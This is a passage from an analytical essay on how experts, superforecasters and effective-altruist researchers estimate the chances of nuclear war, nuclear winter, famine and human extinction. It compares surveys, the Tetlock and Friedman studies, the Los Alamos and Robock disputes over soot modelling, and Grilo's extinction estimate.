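| 2 | The adversary has put its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | The adversary has used a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States has used a nuclear weapon |
| 5 | The adversary has used a nuclear weapon against a US state |

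They had to estimate the chance of moving from each threshold to the next, and could add shortcuts, such as a jump from an alert straight to an attack on a US state. They discussed how escalation might happen but did not share their estimates with each other. The researchers then combined the routes to find the chance that a crisis would end at each threshold, and treated the last threshold as all-out nuclear war.

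For one of the Chinese crises, participants' highest and lowest estimates of the probability of all-out war were twenty orders of magnitude apart, at about 9% and one in a billion trillion. The arithmetic mean of these two estimates is 4.5% and their geometric mean is about one in 100 billion, so the choice of average would matter far more here than it did for Rodriguez.

Part of the spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000 for all-out war, and someone who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion. People who gave the tiniest estimates probably all meant "this won't happen", so the differences among those estimates are not very informative. But even without the most extreme answers, the researchers found that estimates differed by many orders of magnitude. They had hoped to learn whether a North Korean crisis is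 more dangerous than a Russian or Chinese one, but the estimates varied too much to tell.

There are sixteen possible routes from the initial crisis to an attack on a US state. In discussion, most participants stressed how hard it was to know how a crisis would develop, but they gave quite confident estimates. Assuming that an all-out war happened, the average participant put a 70–75% chance on a single route. But for each crisis, participants favoured at least five different routes between them. In one of the Korean crises, one participant was 99.999% sure that all-out war would come directly from the initial crisis, while another was certain that the crisis would cross every threshold in turn.

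Some of this confidence may have come from the answer sheet, which favoured the step-by-step route by making shortcuts optional. Some participants also struggled with conditional probabilities. But among participants who used any shortcuts, those who filled in more were no less confident in their favourite route.

In about two-thirds of cases, participants' figures implied that a nuclear war would most likely end after the adversary's first use and least likely end in an attack on a US state. The Carnegie Endowment calls this optimism about managing escalation, but someone who gave the three possible endings probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% would also qualify, despite seeing a one-in-four chance of all-out war. "Use" also included a test or demonstration outside the adversary's territory, which participants thought the most likely first use. Restraint is easier to expect after an explosion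 over empty sea than after an attack on an air base.

Participants also disagreed about whether the dispute behind a crisis would still matter once someone had used a nuclear weapon. One person at the Korean workshop expected the four crises to develop differently before first use and identically afterwards. Another expected three of them to develop almost identically until first use and then diverge. If the first person is right, a specialist on Korea can add little to forecasts of what happens after a nuclear war begins.

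### Why the workshops found no gap

In the workshops, participants' fields had no relation to how high or low their estimates were. In the 2024 survey, by contrast, the experts' median estimate for a nuclear catastrophe was five times the superforecasters'. These results are compatible, mainly because the workshops were small and the answers varied widely. If nine of the 36 participants were forecasters, and estimates in both groups typically differed from the middle by a factor of 100 in either direction, the measured gap between the groups would be uncertain by a factor of about six. A real fivefold gap could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

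The questions differed too. The survey covered everything that could happen by 2045, including whether a serious crisis would begin, whereas every workshop scenario started with a crisis already under way. If experts are more worried mainly because they expect more crises, the workshops removed the main source of disagreement. The survey gives some support to this explanation, since experts thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO by 2030 was nearly three times as likely as superforecasters did, but the two groups had similar views on whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation. Expecting more crises can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two groups nearly agreed about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

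The workshops also set no deadline. Nuclear specialists generally expected a conflict to develop quickly, and some said a one-year limit would hardly have changed their estimates. Forecasters mostly expected it to develop more slowly and said such a limit would have lowered theirs. Two people who agree about the danger could therefore give very different forecasts for a period as short as the one month in Samotsvety's forecast, though this matters little for a forecast that runs to 2045.

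### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The best evidence that specialists can be more accurate comes from forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. He asked people how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether various borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last 25-year period ended in 2022.

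They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Measure | Proliferation: experts | Proliferation: others | Borders: experts | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average 25-year forecast where the change happened | 72% | 52% | 37% | 41% |
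| Average 25-year forecast where it did not | 9% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |
| Average Brier score over all periods | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Experts on proliferation did clearly better than well-educated generalists. They also beat a rule that always predicted no change, which scored 0.08. They spent only about a minute on each country, so they probably relied on what they already knew. Experts on borders and secession had no advantage over anybody else.

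The proliferation result is based on very few events and experts. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in these years, and only 15 participants counted as proliferation experts, four in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues tested whether the experts' advantage was due to chance by treating 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, although a person who was right about Pakistan over 10 years was usually right about it over 25 as well. The experts still had an advantage in a check that assumed Iran had also acquired the bomb.

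They suggest that proliferation is easier to understand because building a bomb depends on engineering, whose principles scientists know well, while border changes depend on politics. A nuclear war would start with political decisions, often made in a hurry, so it seems more like a border change than a weapons programme. If so, the specialists' good record on proliferation gives little reason to trust their estimates of nuclear war.

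In 1997, Tetlock asked participants directly about nuclear war. On average, proliferation experts gave a 5% chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat within 10 years, and the other participants gave 13%. Over 25 years the figures were 11% and 18%, and over 50 years they were almost the same, at 29% and 30%. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so the experts' 5% would result if about half of them chose 0% and the rest 10%.

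The experts scored better because they gave lower estimates and no war followed, but anyone who gave lower estimates would have scored better, whatever their reasons. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts did worse than the others, scoring 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better).

Experts were less worried than generalists in 1997 and more worried than superforecasters in 2022 and 2024. In both later studies, members of the public gave higher estimates than the experts.

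In 1997, participants' views of deterrence seem to have mattered more than their expertise. Those who thought deterrence fragile gave much higher probabilities of nuclear war, and the correlation rose from 0.55 for the next 10 years to 0.77 for the next 100. Experts and non-experts had almost the same average view of deterrence. The evidence is limited because there were only 34 participants, but specialists' estimates may mostly reflect which theory they find convincing, and non-specialists may find the same theories convincing in similar proportions.

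### Overconfidence among officials

Many people who work on national security never learn how accurate their judgements are. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) measured the accuracy of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They took the survey as part of their courses at four military colleges. They made more than 60,000 judgements about whether statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

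When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Members of the public who took the same survey were about equally overconfident.

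Officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement Friedman put to them. He asked some of them to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%.

Earlier, smaller studies had mixed results. Friedman cites one in which Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident about the Middle East, and another in which American intelligence judgements about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over time. People can also improve quickly. Friedman gave some officials two minutes of reading about their predecessors' overconfidence, and their average score improved from 0.291 to 0.274, although this was still worse than answering 50% every time.

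Most of Friedman's officials were not nuclear scholars, and they were answering from intuition. He advises officials who think something is unlikely to consider a chance nearer 40% than 10%. That is sensible for his questions, because even the statements they rated at 10% were true about a third of the time, but it would be absurd for a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. For such a question, overconfidence would make a specialist's 1% too low, while readiness to believe the statement would make it too high.

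One finding does carry over, which is that people can be overconfident even when they avoid numbers. When Friedman had some officials answer in words, the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Words can also be misunderstood. Williams and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at 30%, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean the odds were good.

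### The tournament three years later

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a more direct comparison of experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations. A sample of the educated public did far worse.

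Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between the groups. On ordinary questions, then, pooling many forecasts matters more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. Pooling helps less with nuclear war, where forecasts vary so much that the result depends on the pooling method.

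Superforecasters did worse than experts at predicting progress in artificial intelligence. They gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. This fits the suspicion that superforecasters underestimate change. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and experts were further off.

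Participants in the tournament also estimated the probability that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives median estimates of 1.5% for 37 superforecasters and 2% for the four nuclear experts who answered. No such attack happened, so someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should now favour the superforecasters by 50.1% to 49.9%.

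The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views on the risks to 2100. So far, then, accuracy on those questions gives no reason to prefer the experts' long-range estimates to the superforecasters', or vice versa.

### What eighty years of peace can test

The chance of going 80 years without a nuclear war is about 92% if the yearly risk is 0.1% and 45% if it is 1%, so this outcome is only about twice as likely at the lower risk. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a 67% chance. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favor would take a total of about 330 years without a nuclear war.

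Forecasts for shorter periods are even harder to test. If there is no nuclear catastrophe by 2045, someone who was undecided between the 2024 survey's experts (5%) and superforecasters (1%) should raise their confidence in the superforecasters only from 50% to 51%. Tetlock's 25 years are weak evidence for the same reason. Even if the yearly risk had been 5%, which almost nobody believes, there would have been a 28% chance of no nuclear war between 1997 and 2022.

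A single nuclear war would be much stronger evidence, because an annual risk of 1% makes one ten times as likely in any year as a risk of 0.1%. Forecasters who give very low figures will therefore look slightly better each year without a war and much worse if one happens. The Brier score, the usual way of scoring forecasts, barely reflects this difference. When an event happens, someone who gave it 1% scores 0.980 and someone who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998.

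Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for disasters instead. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it heavily penalises tiny probabilities for events that occur. A forecaster who says 0.1% every year scores slightly better in each peaceful year than one who says 1%, but needs about 250 peaceful years to make up the difference in their scores from one war.

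Williams and colleagues wanted to test forecasts sooner, so their survey includes some questions that can be scored in 2026, such as how many warheads each country has, and others that can be scored in 2030, such as whether China has invaded Taiwan. They also asked participants to predict what the median expert would say. These predictions can be scored quickly, but a participant can do well by knowing what experts believe, even if the experts are wrong.

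### Who pays for the estimates

If events can't show which side is right, it matters more whether either has an incentive that could bias its estimates. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report on near misses, has argued that funding from governments and companies with a stake in nuclear weapons can compromise scholars' independence. Such funding would probably make deterrence look more reliable than it is, which would lower scholars' estimates of the risk or discourage them from making any.

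Forecasters usually suspect the opposite bias, that people who fear nuclear war choose to study it and then exaggerate the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one team in the tournament observed that most research on nuclear winter (the cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities could cause) seems to come from people who have campaigned for arms control. The team couldn't tell whether the campaigning had influenced the research or the research had led to the campaigning. In the 2024 survey, respondents from advocacy organisations gave higher figures and those from government gave lower ones, which fits both suspicions.

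Tetlock and colleagues expected experts to overstate the danger they study, since doing so makes their work look more important. Over 25 years, the experts' forecasts of proliferation were on average 4 percentage points too high, but the other participants' were 6 points too high, so on this subject at least, the experts did not overstate the danger more than other people.

Effective-altruist donors have an interest too, since they need probabilities to compare causes. They have paid for much of the research that compares experts with forecasters. Effective Ventures, a charity that has housed many of the movement's projects, funded the Carnegie workshops through Longview, and Longview's Matthew Gentzel is listed as a participant. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2024 survey. It and Founders Pledge also helped fund the scoring of Tetlock's old forecasts, though the MacArthur Foundation had supported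 the original work in 1988. One of Tetlock's co-authors works for the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc.

I see little sign that this money influenced the results.

When donors wanted probabilities, the Carnegie Endowment told them that specialists' estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. Tetlock and his co-author from a forecasting company reported that specialists forecast proliferation better than generalists. Funding probably has more influence on which questions researchers ask than on what they find. A donor who wants to compare causes will pay for a survey of probabilities more readily than for years of research in Soviet naval archives, though the archival research might do more to settle how close the Cuban missile crisis came to nuclear war.

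### What specialists know besides a number

Tetlock's proliferation experts seem to have done well because they knew what to look for. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

Tetlock and colleagues suspect that answers to a handful of questions would reproduce most such forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, whether an alliance or a treaty could reassure it, and whether sanctions, attacks or economic help could make it stop. Once a specialist has chosen these questions, an attentive outsider can answer them nearly as well. This would help explain why specialists and generalists often make similar forecasts, because the generalists have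 been reading the specialists.

Specialists on nuclear crises can do something similar. Participants in the Carnegie Endowment's workshops listed many reasons why a government might put its nuclear forces on alert. It might want to frighten its opponent, protect weapons it believes are in danger, separate the United States from its allies, impress people at home or practise. A forecaster needs only one probability for the alert, but a president has to know the reason for it, because more pressure on a government that already fears for its weapons could bring about the launch the president is trying to prevent.

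The workshops also showed how numerical estimates and specialist knowledge could be combined. For each step, the researchers calculated how much a 1% cut in its probability would reduce the chance of an attack on a US state. The result depends on what share of the routes to such an attack, weighted by their probability, pass through that step. Cuts to the last steps reduced the chance most, partly because many participants expected escalation to cross every threshold in turn, and that route includes all of them. But the researchers also thought an earlier step, putting nuclear forces on alert, looked promising as a target for prevention. Participants' figures implied a 40–45% chance that an alert, if it came, would come before another 100 people had died. Historians can study how to prevent alerts because governments have ordered several, whereas nobody can study what follows an exchange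 of nuclear strikes.

The specialists' estimates had little effect on their own advice. At the later workshops, the researchers told each participant which step mattered most in their own estimates and asked for a practical way to make that step less likely. Participants often struggled to think of one, and mostly recommended measures such as hotlines and missile defences, which the researchers suspect they would have recommended anyway.

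The researchers would like to see a version in which small teams reveal their numbers and argue about them, though they worry that people would change their answers to fit in. Tetlock and colleagues give an example of what such arguments could achieve. Suppose that in 1997 one person gave the North Korean government a 20% chance of surviving for ten years, and a 90% chance of building a bomb if it did. Another gave it a 90% chance of surviving, and a 20% chance of building a bomb if it did. Both would have given 18% for a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007, so their average would also have been 18%. If each had known more about the part they put at 90%, and had persuaded the other, they would have agreed on 81%.

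## From nuclear war to human extinction

Most of the estimates so far concern whether a nuclear war will start and how far it will spread. An estimate of existential risk also has to account for whether humanity would survive, because a war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave billions alive.

The explosions alone could not kill everybody. According to 80,000 Hours, an 800-kiloton warhead, the most common size on Russia's land-based missiles, would kill nearly everyone within 2.5 kilometres, an area of about 20 square kilometres. Cities cover about 3.5 million square kilometres, so destroying them all would take about 175,000 such warheads, 14 times the total number of nuclear weapons in existence. Even then, nearly half of humanity lives outside cities.

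In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) reviews other ways people have feared nuclear weapons could cause extinction. In 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, until calculations showed that this was virtually impossible. After the war, the public feared worldwide fallout, and in the 1970s it feared the loss of the ozone layer. The current concern is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests for years.

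### From a burning city to an empty planet

Nuclear winter would end humanity only if a long series of things went wrong. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) assigns the early physical steps to different research communities, from intelligence officers to fire engineers. An estimate of existential risk must also include the steps after harvests fail.

| Link | What someone has to estimate | Who knows most about it |
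|---|---|---|
| War | Whether a nuclear war starts | Nuclear scholars |
| Weapons and targets | How many weapons explode, and how many over cities | Military planners, intelligence officers |
| Fires | What ignites, and whether the fires merge | Weapon-effects modellers, fire engineers |
| Soot | How much the fires make and how high it rises | Fire and atmospheric scientists |
| Cooling | How much sunlight the soot blocks, and for how long | Climate scientists |
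| Famine | How far harvests fall, and whether countries still trade food | Crop scientists, economists |
| Collapse | Whether states and economies break down | Historians, sociologists |
| Failure to recover | Whether the survivors die out or never rebuild | No established field |

Errors compound along the chain. If each of the eight links is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 22. If all the errors are in the same direction, the factor is about 6,600. This may well happen, since someone who is pessimistic about fires is often pessimistic about famine too.

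### A hundred small weapons

Scientists have argued most about the fires and the soot. In 2007 Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Brian Toon of the University of Colorado and their colleagues modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 weapons of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over large cities. In their models, the climate cools by about 1 to 2°C for three to ten years. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, studied the same war in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018). They found a cooling of 0 to 0.5°C, mostly near the poles, and no nuclear winter.

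Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, compares the Los Alamos study with a 2014 version of the other group's work, led by Michael Mills. Both groups used the same climate model but different soot inputs.

| | Mills, Toon, Robock and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Estimated from population density | Measured in a suburb of Atlanta |
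| Fire | A firestorm over each target | A simulated mass fire |
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
| Height of the soot at the start | 9 to 13.5 km | Mostly below 12 km |
| Time for the soot to fall to 37% | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |

The height of the soot matters more than the amount, because rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, while soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. When Reisner and colleagues simulated 5 million tonnes of soot at the height the other group had assumed, they got a similar change in climate. So the two groups largely agree about the effects of soot at that height, but disagree about how it would get there.

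Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that the Atlanta suburb had far too little fuel for a firestorm, in which many fires merge into one rising column. Fire scientists had concluded from studies of the Second World War that a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Robock and colleagues calculated that the Los Alamos simulation had 1.4 kilograms per square metre in the area around the explosion and 9.1 over the whole map. They also objected that Reisner and colleagues had assumed dry, stable air, which leaves out the heat that condensing water adds to a rising plume. They added that the simulation covered only 40 minutes of fire, whereas Hiroshima burned for hours.

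Reisner and colleagues answered with two new simulations, one at the threshold of 40 kilograms and one at about 720. The second produced a firestorm with winds of nearly 180 metres a second, but the team still did not expect much soot to reach the stratosphere.

Neither group simulated a fire in an Indian or Pakistani city. Reisner and colleagues chose Atlanta, partly because a weapons laboratory did not want to name a foreign city as a target. Mills and colleagues simulated no fires and took the height of the smoke from a model of the 1943 Hamburg firestorm and from a Canadian forest fire. Hess points out that the stratosphere begins at about 11 kilometres over Hamburg but at 16 to 19 over India and Pakistan. Soot released there at 9 to 13.5 kilometres would start below the stratosphere, and sunlight would have to heat it and lift it the rest of the way before rain removed it.

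The Los Alamos soot total is also less reassuring than it looks. With so little fuel, it should have been far below the other group's, but Hess reports that Reisner and colleagues assumed all the carbon that burned turned into soot. They therefore probably had too much soot for the fuel burned and too little heat to lift it. The extra soot partly makes up for the missing fuel in the total, but the simulated soot would still not rise high enough.

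In 2020 a third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, published *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. The group simulated the individual plumes with a weather model and fed the soot into a global one. According to ZME Science, the group found cooling of 1 to 1.5°C if the fires burned dense city centres, and little or none if they burned suburbs. This suggests that both earlier groups could be roughly right about the places they had in mind.

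### How much is there to burn?

The fuel data give some support to the naval writer bean's complaint about the soot estimates in effective altruists' research on nuclear winter. Toon and colleagues assumed 11 tonnes of fuel per person in rich countries and half as much in India and Pakistan. The National Academies committee compares the first figure with a survey of Washington, DC, where the amount ranged from 3.2 to 37.9 tonnes per person depending on land use. A district with the 5.5 tonnes per person assumed for India and Pakistan reaches the firestorm threshold at about 7,300 people per square kilometre, but one with half that much fuel per person would need 14,500.

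Engineers who surveyed homes in Kanpur, an Indian city, found an average of 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor. If buildings cover half the ground, two storeys give 30 kilograms per square metre of city, which is below the threshold, and three give 45, which is above it. One extra storey could therefore determine whether a model produces a firestorm.

The threshold is uncertain because it comes from an estimate of 39 kilograms for Hiroshima, the lowest fuel load among the wartime firestorms for which the committee gives figures. That estimate doesn't show that a fire with 30 kilograms would behave differently. But if the threshold is about right, firestorms are unlikely in American cities, where one detailed inventory put the average fuel load at 14 to 21 kilograms. Atlanta's suburbs were a reasonable choice for a war against the United States but a bad one for a war in South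 Asia.

Some effective altruists have responded to the dispute by taking a middle value. 80,000 Hours guesses that the truth lies between the two groups, and *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* blends their models. In the discussion of the latter, a reader objected that a fire either becomes a firestorm or does not, and that Nagasaki's did not. On this view, a forecaster should estimate how many detonations would cause firestorms, then estimate the soot from that number. This method is better because the average of the two models describes a kind of fire that neither group expects.

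### Who funds the two sides

In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Arms Control Today, 2025), the historian Ross argues that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He thinks the laboratories benefit from a strategy that depends on being able to strike first. That strategy makes little sense if a successful first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests. Ross also complains that the laboratories do not work with the university scientists.

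The Livermore result does not fit this pattern well, because Livermore also designs weapons, yet its group found substantial cooling from dense cities. Funding is still a reason to check each side's inputs. The US Department of Energy paid for the Los Alamos work. Open Philanthropy gave Robock and Toon's research about $3 million in 2017 and another $3 million in 2020, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, added $1 million in 2022. Effective altruists and their allies have put about $7 million into one side of the dispute. The number of papers also overstates how much independent support that side has. 80,000 Hours notes that Robock, Toon or both are authors of six of the nine published studies it knows of. Another study, which broadly agrees with theirs, received money from Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons.

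### The National Academies' verdict

Congress ordered the National Academies study in its defence act for 2021. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the Department of Energy's weapons laboratories, paid for it. The committee left out radioactive fallout, which was not in its instructions, and did no modelling of its own. It proposed four scenarios for other scientists to model, with one, 150, 400 and 2,000 detonations.

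The committee did not say which group was right. It found that uncertainty grows at every step and is greatest for fires and emissions and for the effects on food and society. It also found that many earlier studies had assumed unrealistically large wars. Some assumed that countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. In recent work on crops, the best-known worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot, involves about 4,400 detonations. That is more than twice as many as in the committee's largest war. Eos, a geoscience magazine, describes a simulation of a worst-case war in which average temperatures fall by about 10°C within two or three years and sunlight at the surface falls by about 75%.

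A burning city could affect the climate even without a firestorm, which supports the pessimists. Scientists used to assume that only firestorms mattered, because the smoke from ordinary moving fires would stay low. More recent models show that sunlight can lift smoke from the middle of the atmosphere into the stratosphere, and observers have seen large wildfires inject smoke there directly.

The committee recommended that American agencies simulate the same war scenarios in many models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for greenhouse gases. Ross reports that a United Nations panel will publish its own study in 2027, the UN's first since 1988. Neither project is likely to do much to improve estimates of the last two links in the chain.

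### From cooling to famine

The effect on food depends as much on politics as on the weather. In a widely used 2022 crop study, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how many calories would be available in the second year after a war. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could supply 2,380 calories a day for each person if people shared food equally, ate the grain now fed to animals and wasted nothing at home. With 150 million tonnes, it could supply 1,080, which is less than a resting body uses. If countries stopped trading food, average consumption would become inadequate at only about 10 million tonnes.

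Assuming that food is shared equally lowers the estimated death toll in a moderate famine but raises it in an extreme one. If there were only enough food for 1,000 calories a day each, everyone would starve under equal sharing, but about half would live if some people had 2,000 and others nothing. In the second year of the worst case, Australia's main crops and fisheries would produce 24% more than normal. 80,000 Hours cites another study in which New Zealand could still feed itself, and research by Rodriguez suggesting that humanity would probably survive even the loss of 99.9% of its people.

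Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on the 2007 study of the worst case, put the chance that nobody would survive it at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The estimate was informal, but it came from a member of the group that expects the most cooling. Two colleagues he asked also thought the chance was very low.

### How the existential estimates were made

Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the coming century at 1 in 1,000. This includes a collapse from which the survivors never recover. His estimate is a judgement, so nobody can check it step by step. If the chance of a nuclear war in the century is 20–50%, the range 80,000 Hours uses, his estimate implies that between 1 in 500 and 1 in 200 nuclear wars would cause such a catastrophe. That seems high, since "nuclear war" here includes the use of a single bomb on a battlefield.

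80,000 Hours collected eleven estimates and settled on 1 in 10,000. It gives the published range as 0.005% to 1%, but the estimates it lists span a wider range. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, gave a yearly figure that implies a 20% chance by 2100, and another estimate implies a chance of less than one in a billion. 80,000 Hours thought most of its sources had overestimated nuclear winter. It gave most weight to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and sided with the participants who were more sceptical about the climate science.

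Participants in the tournament estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The nuclear experts' median was 0.55% and the superforecasters' was 0.07%. Using the geometric mean of odds instead of the median gives 0.08% and 0.03%, which narrows the gap from eightfold to less than threefold. Because there were only about a dozen nuclear experts, a few very low answers among them could explain the smaller gap.

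Dividing these figures by the same people's estimates of the chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity gives a rough idea of how likely they thought such a war was to lead to human extinction.

| | A tenth of humanity dies by 2100 | Extinction or existential catastrophe | Implied chance of the second, given the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 1 in 15 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 4% | 0.07% | 1 in 57 |
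| 80,000 Hours | 10% | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 |

Oman's figure is at least 600 times lower than the nuclear experts' 1 in 15, even though he was considering a much worse war than one that kills a tenth of humanity. The comparison is rough, because the 1 in 15 comes from dividing one median by another, and some participants may have been thinking of routes to extinction other than famine. But the specialists who gave the highest estimates were experts on nuclear weapons, which helps little in judging the last steps to extinction, since those depend on crops, trade and the survival of small populations. Several of the tournament's teams could hardly imagine fewer than 5,000 people surviving. One pointed out that Antarctica alone has about 5,000 people in summer, though they depend on food brought from elsewhere.

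### Grilo's 1 in 170 billion

Vasco Grilo, an effective-altruist researcher, thinks all these figures are far too high. In early 2024 he estimated the annual chance of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 170 billion. The superforecasters' estimate for the years to 2050 is about 600,000 times higher.

He began with three steps:

- A nuclear weapon explodes in war: 1.31% a year, from a Metaculus forecast of 29% before 2050.
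- The world then has too little food: 4.22%.
- Humanity then dies out: 1 in a million.

The product is 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. The second step is the most detailed. Grilo ran a million simulations in which the number of detonations and the share aimed at cities followed Metaculus forecasts. He used two estimates of how much soot reaches the stratosphere per kiloton, which differ by a factor of 68. For the India–Pakistan war, they give about 50,000 tonnes and 3.2 million tonnes, a range that covers most of the disagreement between Los Alamos and Robock's group. The distribution he fitted to these estimates is so wide that its mean is higher than both. He calculated from the crop study that food would run short at about 84 million tonnes of soot.

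These estimates are not especially optimistic, since his first two steps imply a 4% chance by 2100 of a nuclear war that leaves the world without enough food.

The third step is much weaker. Grilo chose 1 in a million because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. A reader objected that this figure reflects ordinary conditions, whereas the model needs the chance of extinction during a global famine. Taken literally, the figure would mean that famine adds nothing to the risk. Grilo answered that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, and that a famine would make them about as vulnerable as an average species. This could be right, but it is a guess that isn't based on research on food or small populations.

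Grilo then took the geometric mean of this result and his prior, an initial estimate of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year based only on the history of war. This lowered the result by a factor of 93, whereas an arithmetic mean would have halved it.

### Testing the prior

To make the prior, Grilo took annual war deaths from 1816 to 2014 as a share of world population, fitted 111 types of probability distribution to them, and extended the curves to a war that kills everybody (*Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, 2024). He later ran a similar analysis on data from 1400 to 2000.

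The record of past wars cannot support an estimate as low as 1 in 16 trillion a year. If the true risk were 1 in a million a year, the chance of no extinction in those 199 years would still have been 99.98%. The data can therefore hardly be used to distinguish between the two risks, and the difference comes from the shape of the curves far beyond the worst war on record. To cause extinction, a war would have to be 30 to 100 times as deadly as the Second World War.

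Others have extended the same kind of record and got very different answers. In an earlier post, *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo disputes the researcher Stephen Clare's estimate of about 1% over 77 years, or 0.013% a year. Clare's figure is probably too high, because a war would be hard to continue after most people had died. But even a one in two billion chance that Clare is right, with zero risk otherwise, makes the average risk as high as Grilo's prior, and few people can be that sure of anything about war.

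All 111 of Grilo's models were fitted to the same wars, none of which included a nuclear exchange or a nuclear winter. Using many models instead of one, which Grilo offers as a defence, doesn't fill that gap in the data. Extending the data back to 1400 adds four centuries of wars that also lack both. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction would require events that have been either very improbable in the past or entirely unprecedented. The record of past wars is informative only about the improbable events.

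A commenter on the earlier post objected that Grilo treated each year as a separate draw. The years of a world war belong together, and splitting them up makes the largest wars look smaller. Another critic argued that when a model gives a risk as low as 1 in 170 billion, most of the real risk lies in the possibility that the model is wrong. Similarly, if a program meant to print random digits prints 200 zeros in a row, it almost certainly has a bug, because the chance of a working program doing that is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Grilo accepted the general point and said that his estimate of 1 in a million already allowed for unknown dangers.

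If we drop the prior and use Oman's range instead of the mammal lifespan, Grilo's first two steps give a chance of extinction by 2100 of between 1 in 240,000 and 1 in 2.4 million. This estimate is still rough, because Oman had in mind a worse famine than the one at Grilo's threshold. It is at least 24 times lower than 80,000 Hours' estimate and about 900 to 9,000 times higher than Grilo's.

| Estimate | Event | Chance | What it took from fire, climate and food science |
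|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within a century | 1 in 1,000 | A judgement about famine after a war |
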